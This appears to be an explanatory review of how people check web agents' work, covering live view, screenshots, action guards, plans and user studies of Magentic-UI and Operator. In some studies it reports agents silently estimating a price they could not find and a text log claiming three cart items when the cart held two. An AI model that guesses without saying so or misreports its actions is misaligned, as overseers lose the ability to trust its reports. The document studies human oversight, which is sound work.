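# How people check a web agent's work: live view, co-tasking and visual review

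## Web agents and the ways a person can check them

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in a web browser. The user describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent clicks, types, scrolls and reads pages until it has an answer or has done what the user asked. Web agents are one kind of computer-use agent, the wider class of AI systems that operate a screen as a person does and can also work in desktop programs. Some tasks produce information, such as a list of flats or the price of a ticket, which the user can check before relying on it. Others end in a booking, a payment or a submitted form, and a user who checks only afterwards may be unable to undo a mistake.

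The agent repeats a short cycle until it stops. *AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) describes this cycle for an agent called SeeAct. A language model that accepts images examines a screenshot of the current page and describes the next action in words. The system then matches those words to one element in the page's HTML (the code from which the browser draws the page), such as a button or a search box, and acts on it. The next cycle starts from a screenshot of the changed page. The agent that Yoran and colleagues built on top of SeeAct also keeps a plan, which the model can revise at every step, and a memory buffer, which carries facts from one page to the next.

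In one of their examples, a visitor to New York wants an early-morning fitness class. The agent has to find nearby gyms on a map and then look for a timetable on each gym's website. Each stage takes several cycles, and a mistake in either can spoil the answer. The agent might skip a gym, for example, or read the timetable for the wrong day. Every cycle produces a picture of the page, a sentence or two of stated reasoning, and an action. Nearly everything an interface can show the user about the run comes from that material.

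### Finding an error before correcting it

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) imagine a person who asks an agent to buy museum tickets. The person can edit the plan so that the agent prefers the museum's own website to a reseller, take over the browser if the agent struggles, and refuse to approve the payment. But if the agent picks tickets for the wrong day, or the museum is closed on the day the person named, these controls don't help until the person notices the problem and defines it well enough to say what should change.

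People check a web agent's work using its trace, the record of the run that the interface shows them, which includes the plan, actions, stated reasons, summaries and screenshots. A trace needs enough detail to show the error but must be short enough that somebody will read it. If checking takes longer than doing the task by hand, the agent saves no time, and users may respond by checking less. The stated reasons also call for some caution because, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out, a model's explanation may not match the process that produced its output.

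### When people check

A person can look for errors before, during or after a run. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and sorted what they did into four forms of oversight work:

- A priori control means setting limits before handing over any task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. On the web, the nearest equivalent is a list of sites that the agent may visit.
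- Co-planning means that person and agent agree on a plan before the agent acts. The developers drafted plans with the agent, argued with it about them, and cut large tasks into small ones.
- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent's logs or reasoning as it works, and pausing or stopping it when something looks wrong.
- Post hoc review means checking and correcting the output once the run has ended. Applied to a web agent, this is post-hoc verification.

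These developers used software agents, which write and change code, not web agents. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' company, Microsoft. The four forms are a sensible way to divide up the work, but the interviewers asked explicitly about the time before, during and after a run. Dhanorkar and colleagues treat the forms as an organising device.

How much time people spend on each form is less likely to carry over to the web. The developers rarely monitored their agents in real time and talked mostly about reviewing the work afterwards. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers handed over small, simple tasks that finished quickly. When developers review afterwards, they can also see exactly which lines changed and run tests against them. A person whose web agent has bought the wrong ticket can do neither, and has no simple way to undo the purchase. Watching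 and approving therefore seem likely to matter more on the web than they did in these interviews. Several developers also treated the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done, which is risky in either setting because a plan can only show what the agent was going to do.

### Magentic-UI

Most of the evidence on how people check web agents comes from a single interface, Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Magentic-UI* as a team of agents coordinated by an Orchestrator, which talks to the user, draws up the plan, assigns the work and writes the final answer. WebSurfer operates the browser, Coder writes and runs programs, and FileSurfer finds and converts files. The Orchestrator treats the user as another member of the team and can pass them a question or a step, though its instructions are to try the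 other agents first.

A plan in Magentic-UI is a list of steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. For a request to make a spreadsheet of the latest papers on computer use, the plan has two steps: WebSurfer searches for the papers, then Coder builds the file. Mozannar and colleagues chose a list over a small computer program, which would have been more flexible, because they judged that users would find a program harder to understand. During the run, the Orchestrator keeps a ledger of whether the current step is complete, whether the plan needs changing, and which agent should do what next.

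The plans are coarse. On three of the four test sets that Mozannar and colleagues tried, the median plan had only two steps, so a single step can cover dozens of clicks. A user who reads the plan can spot a wrong website or a missing stage, but not a wrong price copied from the right page, because that error would happen within a step.

Mozannar and colleagues explain the interface with the example of an employee who needs a shuttle to work the next day. The employee types the task into the input box, and the Orchestrator replies with a plan in an editor. In this co-planning stage, the employee enters the correct booking link and clarifies the pick-up spot, either by editing the steps or by sending a message. Execution starts only when the employee accepts the plan.

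The screen then divides into three parts. A narrow strip on the left lists the user's sessions. Next to it, a text panel logs the task, the steps of the plan and a description of each action. When a step is finished, its actions collapse under a summary. The browser panel on the right shows a live view of the agent's browser and keeps screenshots that the system takes at regular intervals during the run. Pressing the icon beside an action in the text panel opens the screenshot for that action, so the user can compare what the agent wrote about a page with a picture of the page itself.

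In the example, the employee wants a different seat from the one the agent chose. They interrupt, click on the seat they want in the agent's browser, and hand control back. Sharing the execution in this way is called co-tasking. When the booking reaches payment, Magentic-UI prompts the employee to enter the card details and approve the booking. Meanwhile, the employee has started a second session, which summarises new papers in their research area. A marker beside each session shows whether it is waiting for input.

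At the end, the Orchestrator presents a final answer, and the employee reviews the agent's actions to verify that it booked the right shuttle. They could also ask in the chat. The Orchestrator replies immediately if it already has the information it needs, or makes a new plan if it has to browse more. The employee will need the shuttle again, so they save the plan for next time.

The approval step in this story relies on an action guard, a check that stops the agent before a risky or irreversible action until the user agrees. Magentic-UI's guard has two stages:

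1. The software looks up a label that the developers gave to that type of action in advance. Scrolling carries the label "never irreversible" and goes ahead. Uploading a file is "always irreversible", so the system stops and the user must approve or refuse. Clicking a button is "maybe irreversible", since one button opens a menu and another spends money.
2. Only the "maybe" cases reach this stage. A language model acting as judge reads the proposed action and determines whether the user has to approve it.

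According to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, users can set the guard to require their consent for every click, and they can restrict the agent to a list of allowed websites. But the guard tests whether an action would be hard to undo, so a mistake that is easy to undo, such as picking the wrong date in a calendar, could well pass without a prompt. The wrong date would then stay in the booking until the payment page, where the prompt gives the user a last chance to notice it, provided they check the date and not only the request to pay.

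### What the products offer

Commercial agents have many of the same elements, in different proportions. The products change quickly, so even year-old descriptions can mislead. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now states at the top that the earlier agent mode is gone, and OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said the company's Atlas browser would stop working on August 9, 2026.

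In their place, OpenAI has several ways for ChatGPT to use the web. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a remote computer that keeps working after the user closes their laptop. *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* covers a browser on the user's own machine, where the user and agent see the same page. Users can also let ChatGPT work in their regular Chrome browser, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. Anthropic's main offering is an extension that places a chat panel beside the page and lets the Claude model act in the user's Chrome tabs, as *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* give more detail on approval prompts.

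The table follows those guides as they stood in late 2026. A dash means that the guides do not mention the element.

| Element | OpenAI cloud browser | OpenAI built-in browser | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live view | At sign-in and during takeover; no continuous view described | Yes, user and agent see the same page | Yes, in the user's own browser |
| Saved screenshots | Screenshots to check; storage not described | – | – |
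| Text log | Progress appears in the conversation | – | Saved conversations |
| Takeover | Yes, through a link, on phone or computer | User can sign in and browse in the same window | No separate hand-over; the browser is the user's own |
| Approval prompts | For new websites and for actions that are hard to reverse | For new websites and before sending sensitive information | Vary with the chosen mode; some actions always need permission |
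| Chat | Yes | Yes | Yes, beside the page |

Users need different habits for the cloud browser and the two local ones. The cloud browser is attractive because nobody has to be present, so its user depends on the prompts during the run and on the result afterwards. OpenAI tells users to check the result and its sources before relying on them. A local browser is easy to watch, though the user may well be doing something else.

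Anthropic's defaults have moved in the same direction. In the older version of its side panel, a user who chose manual approval first received a plan to approve, listing the websites and the approach. The newer panel has no such plan, and by default Claude reviews each of its own actions for safety and pauses only when it needs the user. Anthropic still advises people to stay close when money or important files are at stake. Its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* adds that the user should stop the task at once if Claude turns to unrelated topics or opens unexpected websites. This advice is sound, but users can follow it only if they are watching, which the default mode is designed to make unnecessary.

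The companies also set different limits on payments. OpenAI's cloud browser asks for the user's approval before it pays for something or confirms a booking. Claude in Chrome is not allowed to make purchases even with the user's permission, so the employee in the shuttle example would have to complete the payment themselves.

In August 2026, the tester in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* found that the cloud browser could fetch and analyse data from signed-in websites. However, it did not work at all from Safari on a Mac, and the takeover screen sometimes froze. This was one person's trial the day after the launch, but it shows that a feature can appear in a maker's guide and still fail when the user needs it.

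### AssistantBench, a source of test questions

To test whether any of these elements helps people catch errors, researchers need tasks that agents get wrong and whose correct answers are known. AssistantBench, a set of 214 web questions that Yoran and colleagues published in 2024, has served as a model for such tasks. A typical question is which Daniel Craig film under 150 minutes on Netflix in the United States has the highest IMDb rating.

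Yoran and colleagues first asked 18 people for web searches they had recently needed to do that took at least several minutes. Crowdworkers then wrote variations on these, and 35 specialists in fields such as biology and the visual arts contributed questions from their work. Every question needed a definite answer that was unlikely to change soon, so that a program could mark responses to it. Contributors recorded each answer, the pages that confirm it and an explanation of how to find it. The answers come from 525 pages on 258 websites.

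The questions were very hard for systems at the time. Using GPT-4 Turbo, SeeAct scored 4.1 per cent on the main test set and the improved agent scored 11.1 per cent, partly because both often gave no answer. The best system of any kind scored about 26 per cent by answering from the model's memory whenever the web agent gave no answer. Magentic-UI reached 27.6 per cent in the spring of 2025. These scores are now out of date, but the questions stayed in use. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) records runs on 33 of them with 12 models, the newest being GPT-5, from August 2025.

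Studies of checking need tasks that agents sometimes get wrong, because a person can only catch errors if the agent makes some. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote three tasks inspired by AssistantBench, choosing them partly because Magentic-UI sometimes got them wrong. In one, the agent has to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets, if they go four times a year. The final answer is a single sum of money, so to check it the user has to find out which prices the agent read, for which ages and on which days.

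## What twelve people used to check one web agent

In one-hour sessions in spring 2025, twelve people each gave Magentic-UI the aquarium question and tried to judge its answer. The researchers noted which parts of the interface people used to check the agent's work, which aids they wished for, and whether the final result was right.

Mozannar and colleagues published the first account of these sessions in July 2025, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues analysed them further in February 2026. The tasks, participant numbers and many quotations match, so a finding that appears in both papers is still based on the same twelve people.

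### The sessions

All twelve worked for a large technology firm and had some experience of agents. In the previous 30 days, ten had used a research agent, which searches for information and writes up what it finds, and six had used a computer-use agent. None had used Magentic-UI. They watched a demonstration, supervised a practice task, and then ran three tasks at the same time:

- Order a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant called TangleTown. (In the later paper's wording, the agent only has to add the pizza to the cart.)
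- Find all the appetisers with tuna on the website JustOneCookbook, and save their names and links in an alphabetical file.
- Work out how much the family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

The researchers picked tasks whose results needed checking and that were likely to trigger the agent's questions and approval prompts. Running the tasks at the same time encouraged people to leave one and come back to it later. Eight of the twelve said they would want to work this way anyway, largely because the agent was slow.

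Participants thought aloud throughout, then filled in questionnaires and answered interview questions. Most of the evidence on how they checked the agent's work comes from remarks that the researchers sorted into themes by hand.

Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or start again, and the researchers judged the combined result of person and agent. A wrong result therefore means the agent made a mistake and the person missed it, accepted it or failed to correct it.

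### What people used and what they asked for

The table gives the number of people, out of twelve, who used each element to check the agent's work.

| Element | First account, July 2025 | Later analysis, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Live view | 7 | 7 |
| Text | 6 | 6 |
| Screenshots | 6 | 7 |
| Co-tasking | 4 | 4 |
| Code | 3 | 3 |
| Chat | 2 | 2 |

The papers also list which participants used each element. In the later analysis, eleven of the twelve looked at the web pages in some form: four used live view but not screenshots, four used screenshots but not live view, and three used both. The twelfth person appears on none of the lists and said they preferred text.

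Four others said they preferred the visual elements. One of the four added that text might serve blind people better, because a screen reader can read it aloud. Another said that people's attention drifts while an agent works, until they think "oh, wait a second, what actually happened?" That person found screenshots a good way to review the key points.

Several people wanted the interface to have fewer words and more pictures. One asked for two or three words beside the cursor in the live view to explain the current action. One asked for a flow diagram of the steps. Five asked for annotated screenshots, with the relevant parts of the page highlighted or labelled. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later tested versions of the diagram and the annotations with other tasks.

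The table doesn't reliably rank the elements. Only one more person used each of the most-used elements than used text, and a different twelve people could easily have reversed the order. The twelve were not a random sample of users, but even if they had been, seven out of twelve would fit a true share anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. People also had more chances to use some elements than others, because the live view is only useful while the agent is working, and there is no code to read unless the agent has written some.

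More importantly, the counts don't measure how well participants checked with each element. The most thorough participant, who went through the code and every screenshot, appears on five of the six lists, and so does the participant whose checking Mozannar and colleagues describe as cursory. Glancing at a screenshot counts the same as carefully comparing its prices with the final answer.

The requests need even more caution. One person mentioned a flow diagram, which a designer could try. The other eleven did not reject the idea and may never have thought of it. Five people asked for annotations, which suggests a shared difficulty, probably finding one relevant detail on a crowded page. But annotations may not solve it, and none of them had an annotated screenshot to try.

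### How often the results were wrong

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the outcome of every attempt. There were more attempts than participants because some people changed the plan after getting a first answer, and the researchers scored both versions.

| Outcome | Pizza order | Tuna recipes | Aquarium passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Acceptable | – | 4 | – |
| Wrong | 1 | 5 | 10 |
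| Unfinished, out of time | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Unfinished, technical fault | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The results were wrong in 1 of 9 completed pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium answers. In total, 16 of 31 results were wrong, even though the participants had a live view, screenshots, a text log and a chat box, and knew that a researcher was watching.

In the one wrong pizza order, the log disagreed with the shopping cart. For most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible on the page. Four recipe lists were marked "acceptable". Three of these were reasonable but incomplete, and the agent had reached them by a route the researchers had not expected. In the fourth case, the participant noticed an error and didn't mind it. The task asked for all the recipes, so a strict marker would have passed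 one list out of ten.

The three tasks differ in how easily a person can see a mistake. A glance at the cart shows whether it holds one Hawaiian pizza. A list of five recipes looks complete to anyone who does not know about a sixth, and a total does not show the prices that were added to get it. This would explain why the aquarium task went worst, but the agent may just have made more mistakes on that task. The figures do not separate how often the agent went wrong from how often the person left the mistake uncorrected.

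Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report wrong results by task, not by what each person had looked at, so we cannot tell which element helped. For example, we do not know whether the seven people who used the live view did better than the five who did not.

Half of the finished results were wrong, but participants still found Magentic-UI pleasant to use. It averaged a good score of 74.58 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-statement questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Nine of the twelve agreed that it was easy to use, and eleven did not find it unnecessarily complex, though only five said they would like to use it frequently. The scale does not measure whether users catch the system's mistakes.

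### The aquarium task

The sum is simple once somebody has the right prices. Let *A* be the price of an adult ticket, *Y* the price for the five-year-old, and *M* the price of the annual membership. The two-year-old adds nothing, because children aged three and under always enter free, according to the Seattle Aquarium. If tickets cost the same on every visit, then

saving = 4 × (2*A* + *Y*) − *M*.

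An error in any price causes a larger error in the saving. If the agent gets the child's price wrong by 5 dollars, the saving is off by 20 dollars, while the same error in the adult price puts it off by 40.

The most common mistake concerned *Y*. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one and carried on. Three of the six people affected noticed, but none of them went on to get the correct answer. They still had to find the price themselves or get the agent to look again, and noticing the error made neither easier.

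The Seattle Aquarium's ticket price varies by date, while its membership price stays the same. Three participants noticed this. One wanted the calculation to use the average ticket price, another the highest price and the third only weekend prices. Any of these could be right for a particular family. The question specifies four visits in a year but not their dates, so it has no single correct answer until somebody chooses the days.

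The aquarium's website also has a separate price for Washington state residents, which visitors claim by ticking a box. The agent left the box unticked, so it treated the family as non-residents. Two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked them about residency and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both then asked for resident prices but didn't get them.

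Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared this choice with the agent's response to a similar question about the Seattle Children's Museum, whose website shows all the prices on one page. There, the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in Washington. On both sites it took whichever price was easiest to reach, so the page layout determined its assumption about where the family lived, which only the user could confirm.

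These assumptions account for fewer of the ten wrong answers than one might expect, because the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else. An answer marked correct could therefore have been wrong for someone who lived in Washington and never noticed the unticked box.

The action guard was of little use against the guess that spoiled the answer, because estimating a ticket price does nothing that would need undoing. It did make the agent ask permission before adding items to a cart, but six of the twelve people considered that step harmless and the request unnecessary.

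### How people decided whether to look closer

Few participants went through the agent's work from beginning to end. For four of them, the review centred on the final result, though the two papers describe this slightly differently. Mozannar and colleagues report that the four reviewed after the final result appeared, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that they concentrated on the result instead of the trace. The first, milder description seems safer, because three of the four are also listed among the people who used both text and screenshots.

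Another four looked into the details only when something in the output seemed wrong. One of them described starting with the summary, clicking into it at any sign of inaccuracy, and then comparing it with the screenshots. This saves a lot of reading but only catches errors that are visible in the output. An estimated youth price produces a believable total, so someone who doesn't know roughly what the aquarium charges has no reason to check the details.

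Eight people in another study, *When Should Users Check?* (2025), worked backwards in much the same way on five tasks each. They first decided whether the outcome looked right. If it didn't, they searched the history for the cause, often by skimming the list of actions or sliding through a recording of screenshots. In 5 of the 40 trials, they failed to identify an error. Three of those trials involved the cooking game Overcooked. In these, participants saw that the outcome was wrong but missed the agent's first mistake, because the agent had carried on after it and they expected it to correct itself.

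Three of the twelve Magentic-UI users had doubts about the answer but accepted it anyway. One saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from a site other than the official one, said this defeated the point, and concluded, "I'm just gonna trust it." A better display would not have helped this person, because they had already seen the problem. Their decision may have been sensible, since nobody in the session was going to buy a pass. People spending their own money might check more carefully, though they would also be more likely to be busy with other things.

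Effort probably played a part as well. Nine participants complained that the text, plans or screenshots were too long, too repetitive or too loosely tied to meaningful steps. Four found it easy to pick up a run they had left, but two, including the most thorough checker, found it hard.

These habits all come from people's first hour with the system. Eight of the twelve made requests without knowing whether the agent could handle them, partly to learn what it could do, and they expected that with more time they would know where to direct their checks. That may happen, but they could equally learn that the agent is usually right and stop checking.

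### People changed what counted as correct

At least seven of the twelve people revised what they wanted after seeing some or all of the result. Five added items to their food order once they had seen the menu. Three changed the format of an output while the agent was producing it as they had instructed. When there were problems with the restaurant's website, one person asked for a table comparing several vendors.

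Participants also had their own ideas of what was good enough. One noticed that the agent had returned only five of the six tuna recipes the task required, but decided that five would probably do.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) had already described this behaviour among people who check the output of language models. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, they watched nine developers grade a model's answers while drawing up the grading criteria. The developers needed criteria before they could grade, but they discovered many of them by grading. Two developers first rejected any answer with an extracted name that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the names were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and they doubt that more time would have ended it, because the criteria depended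 on which answers the developers happened to see.

Drift can mean that people are learning what they want or that they are lowering their standards to fit what the system delivers, and the two look alike to an observer. The person who added a side dish after reading the menu had learned something, but the one who settled for five recipes may only have been tired of waiting.

Four participants wanted to return to the step where something had gone wrong, change it and let the agent continue from there. *HANSEL* (2026) describes a later prototype that partly allows this by letting users correct mistakes, such as a wrong search location, in a live copy of the page the agent had used. Four participants also wanted to answer approval prompts with their own alternative, but Magentic-UI only let them accept or refuse.

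### Whether better agents would still need checking

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that users will probably still have to review an agent's work as models improve. A more capable agent will carry out instructions better, but it cannot follow instructions that the user has not thought of yet. People have preferences they do not think to mention, form others only when they see results, and differ over what is good enough.

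*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for this. The researchers recorded 20 people as each worked with an agent on 20 web tasks, ten set by the researchers and ten chosen by the participant. People often stepped in because the agent had made an error or could not manage a drop-down menu, but they also did so over preferences they had left out of their request. For instance, someone might ask for toothpaste and mention a brand only after seeing what the agent was about to pick.

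In the same recordings, Guo and colleagues found that people intervened less on tasks they had chosen themselves. They took an average of 0.9 out of 7.0 steps themselves on those tasks, compared with 1.6 out of 8.7 on the set tasks. This casts doubt on unstated preferences as the main cause of intervention, since people would presumably have stronger preferences about their own tasks. The comparison is weak because the chosen tasks may just have been easier, but it fits the view that much of what users do at present is fix the agent's mistakes.

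A better agent would also fix much of the trouble in the Magentic-UI sessions. It would scroll down to the appetisers and find the youth price, and nobody would have to decide whether five recipes out of six were enough. Agents already recover from many errors without help, including 725 of the 1,403 that *When to Intervene?* (2026) covers in browsers and desktop programs. Recovery is probably easiest when the page shows the problem, as it does after a click on the wrong menu. But if an agent leaves a residency box unticked, the site shows a valid price on a normal page, and even a very good agent would see no sign of a mistake.

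The argument holds for choices like residency and the days of the visits, and for the person who wants to see the menu before deciding, but it doesn't follow that users must review a finished run to make those choices. The agent could have asked about residency and dates at the start. Six of the twelve participants said they wanted more questions of this kind, and two of them preferred to get the questions in a single interruption. Answering two questions takes much less effort than reading a trace. Asking at the start would have removed the hidden choices from the aquarium task, though it would not have helped the people who changed their order after seeing the menu.

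This solution requires the agent, or a second model watching it, to recognise which of the agent's choices matter to the user. Current models do this only some of the time. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the records of real sessions with software agents, each cut off just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions. The models had to identify that decision and the evidence for it. Even with a method that organised the records for them, no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the test's measures. Choices on the web may be easier or harder to spot than choices in code, but users cannot yet assume that an agent that asked no questions had nothing important to ask.

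## Live view and short explanations at the cursor

A live view lets a person spot a mistake in time to stop it. The text log also updates during the run, but it holds only the agent's description of the page. In the one wrong pizza order that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recorded, the participant had asked for pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that three items were going into the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

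### What a moving page reveals

Loops and delays are easier to recognise on screen than in a text log. One participant told Mozannar and colleagues that with a text-only agent "you wouldn't necessarily know why it's taking so long", whereas a visible browser made it easier to see where the agent was repeating itself. In one session, the agent kept trying to scroll left on a page that did not allow it. A user watching the live view can see that the page isn't moving, which would be harder to notice in a log of similar sentences that each seem reasonable.

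A delay is worth looking into. When Mozannar and colleagues ran the system on WebVoyager, a set of web-browsing test tasks, the median successful run took 114 seconds and the median unsuccessful run took 237. They think the agent was probably trying several approaches on the tasks it got wrong. The live view lets a person see whether a slow agent is working through a long list or repeating the same steps. Some unsuccessful runs were quick, so a fast run doesn't prove that the answer is right.

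Other mistakes are visible in the page's content. In the Magentic-UI sessions, the agent looked for hotels on a blog instead of a travel agency's site, and it picked Monday prices after the participant had asked for a weekend day. A user who remembers the request could see either mistake at a glance. The site or date may well appear in the log too, but only in one line among many.

A live view shows only the part of the page that the agent has scrolled to, and a wrong price looks much like a right one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem with a coding agent. They gave 36 participants some code that was correct, some with a defect that passed the automatic checks, and some with a defect that made the checks fail. Participants readily identified the defects that caused a visible failure, but often missed those that passed the checks,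 while feeling highly confident.

On the web, a loop or an error message resembles the failed check, and an estimated youth price resembles the silent defect. If the comparison holds, a live view helps people notice when an agent is in difficulty, but helps much less when a smooth run ends in a wrong answer.

### Someone has to be looking

All of this depends on someone being at the screen at the right moment, like the participant who caught the unticked residency box. But most participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later.

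One user said that "watching what it's doing the whole time .. defeats the whole purpose." The same person was uncomfortable with an unpredictable process acting on their behalf and did not want to use such agents at all. With a live view, this user would either waste time watching the agent or worry about what it was doing.

Another participant felt confident leaving several tasks to run because "it looks like a lot of safeguards have been implemented." The same participant trusted the aquarium prices from an unofficial site, a mistake the action guard was not designed to catch.

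Even people who mean to watch an agent may stop. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues held 12 interviews about coding agents. One person said they scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked, and another said they gave it a prompt, did something else and came back to see what it had built. A third checked closely at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Dissanayake and colleagues link this to older automation research, which found that people monitor reliable machines less. A web agent that fails once in fifty runs may therefore fail with nobody watching, even if its user watched all of the first ten runs.

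A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists four components of effective oversight: knowing what the system can and cannot do, observing it sufficiently, having meaningful control over it, and intervening in time. A live view lets the user observe the agent, and a takeover button gives them some control, but neither helps them intervene in time if they are in another window.

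Alternatively, the agent can ask for help when it needs it, so the person doesn't have to watch. Microsoft's prerelease guide to human supervision describes an agent that contacts a person chosen in advance when it needs confirmation or more information. This depends on the agent recognising that it needs help, which Magentic-UI failed to do with the aquarium's youth price.

Another alternative is a short video replay, which *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes as one kind of evidence of how an agent carried out its task. Someone who had been away could still see the agent's loops and hesitations, but it would be too late to stop a payment.

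### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Two experiments have examined what happens when people supervise a run. The first looked at dark patterns, which are page designs that steer people into choices against their interests, such as a pre-ticked consent box. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock websites in the style of well-known shopping, social media and video sites, and put one dark pattern in each.

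Their 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's web agent at the time, on eight. The researchers varied the order of tasks and conditions between participants and did not tell them that the study was about manipulation. When supervising, participants watched a recording of Operator, with its plan as text in one panel and its browser in the other. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping as disagreement.

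In Tang and colleagues' table, the share of participants who avoided the dark pattern was higher when they supervised than when they worked alone in ten of the 16 tasks, and lower in two. In the other four, everyone avoided it in both conditions. Tang and colleagues write that participants were less likely to fall for the dark pattern in 14 tasks when they supervised, but 14 is the number of tasks in which supervising was at least as good as working alone.

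Operator's own behaviour probably explains part of the supervisors' success. Tang and colleagues had first tested it without a supervisor, and it avoided the dark pattern in 11 of the 16 tasks. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, the supervisors in those 11 tasks only had to let the video run, and between 91 and 100 per cent of them avoided the manipulation. The other five tasks, in which Operator had stopped to ask the user what to do, are a better test of what the supervisor adds.

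| Dark pattern | How it works | Avoided it alone | Avoided it while supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults | A harmful setting is already selected | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | Confusing wording leads to the wrong choice | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | The site pushes the user to share information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | The page disguises something relevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
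| Forced registration | An optional account looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

The percentages are consistent with groups of ten to twelve people, so each difference depends on only a few participants. Across all the groups, there were about 18 successes in 55 attempts without supervision and 29 in 55 with it. That is a worthwhile gain if it holds up in a larger study. But the supervisors still fell for the manipulation nearly half the time, in tasks where the agent had probably asked them to decide.

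Some of the successes were also incomplete. Supervisors often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Ending the task avoids the dark pattern, sometimes without the supervisor recognising it, but the supervisor doesn't get what they wanted to buy.

### Narrowed and divided attention

Tang and colleagues also found signs that supervisors noticed less on the page. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66 per cent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 per cent of tasks they did alone. With 176 tasks in each condition, the difference is about a dozen answers and could easily be chance.

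Four participants said afterwards that they had looked only at the item Operator selected, and two had inspected only the tab it opened. Another said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. One participant accepted Operator's choice of bin bags during the task, then went back to the website, noticed that the bags might be smaller, and said they would not have chosen them.

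Eight people also complained that the split screen made them switch back and forth between the text and the browser, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had done something, because the screen showed its actions but not its reasons. One of them saw it choose a product and assumed that the product was the cheapest. Tang and colleagues argue that this guessing took up attention that people could have used to examine the page.

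This is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment cannot confirm it because every supervisor saw the same split screen, with no single-panel group for comparison. The recordings may also have caused some of the tunnelling. They showed only the pages and tabs the agent visited, so even an attentive viewer would have missed the rest while they played. A real live view has the same limitation until the person takes over the browser or opens the site separately.

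### Preventing problems and correcting them

In the second experiment, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four oversight strategies on live websites with 48 participants. They describe each strategy by its "delegation structure", which is roughly how the person and agent divide the work, and its "engagement level", which is how involved the person stays. Some of the strategies were plan-based.

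Chen and colleagues distinguish exposure, which is how often the agent did something problematic, from correction, which is whether the person managed to intervene once the problem was visible. The choice of strategy affected exposure more reliably than correction. With plan-based strategies, agents took problematic actions less often, but people did not improve as much at stopping the ones that remained.

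A ticket purchase shows how this could happen. If the plan names the museum's own website, the agent is less likely to visit a reseller, so the user is less likely to have to deal with a reseller's fees. But the agent might reach the right site and then add cancellation insurance that nobody asked for. The user would have to notice the extra line, realise that it calls for a decision, and stop the agent before it moves on. Even a good plan wouldn't make these steps easier if it didn't mention insurance.

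The interviews support this reading. Chen and colleagues found that intervention depended partly on the controls people had and partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement. A pause button doesn't help someone who sees the insurance go into the basket and assumes it is a normal part of the checkout. Tang and colleagues similarly found that supervisors mostly accepted what Operator did, but almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it.

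The success rate for correction is also hard to estimate when a strategy prevents most problematic actions, because few are left for people to correct. The weaker result for correction could therefore reflect limited data as much as a true lack of effect. Participants did not consistently rate any one strategy best, and their ratings differed most clearly between situations in how much they trusted the agent.

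Asking people to watch more closely is unlikely to be enough. A live view can help with only one of the two outcomes, correction, and only if something on the screen shows the person that this click matters more than the last twenty.

### Putting the reason beside the pointer

One Magentic-UI participant suggested showing a two- or three-word explanation at the cursor, which could provide that kind of signal. Suppose the agent is about to choose a museum ticket. The pointer moves to the ticket, the words "cheapest adult ticket" appear beside it for a few seconds, and then the agent clicks. The user sees the action, its place on the page and the reason for it at the same time.

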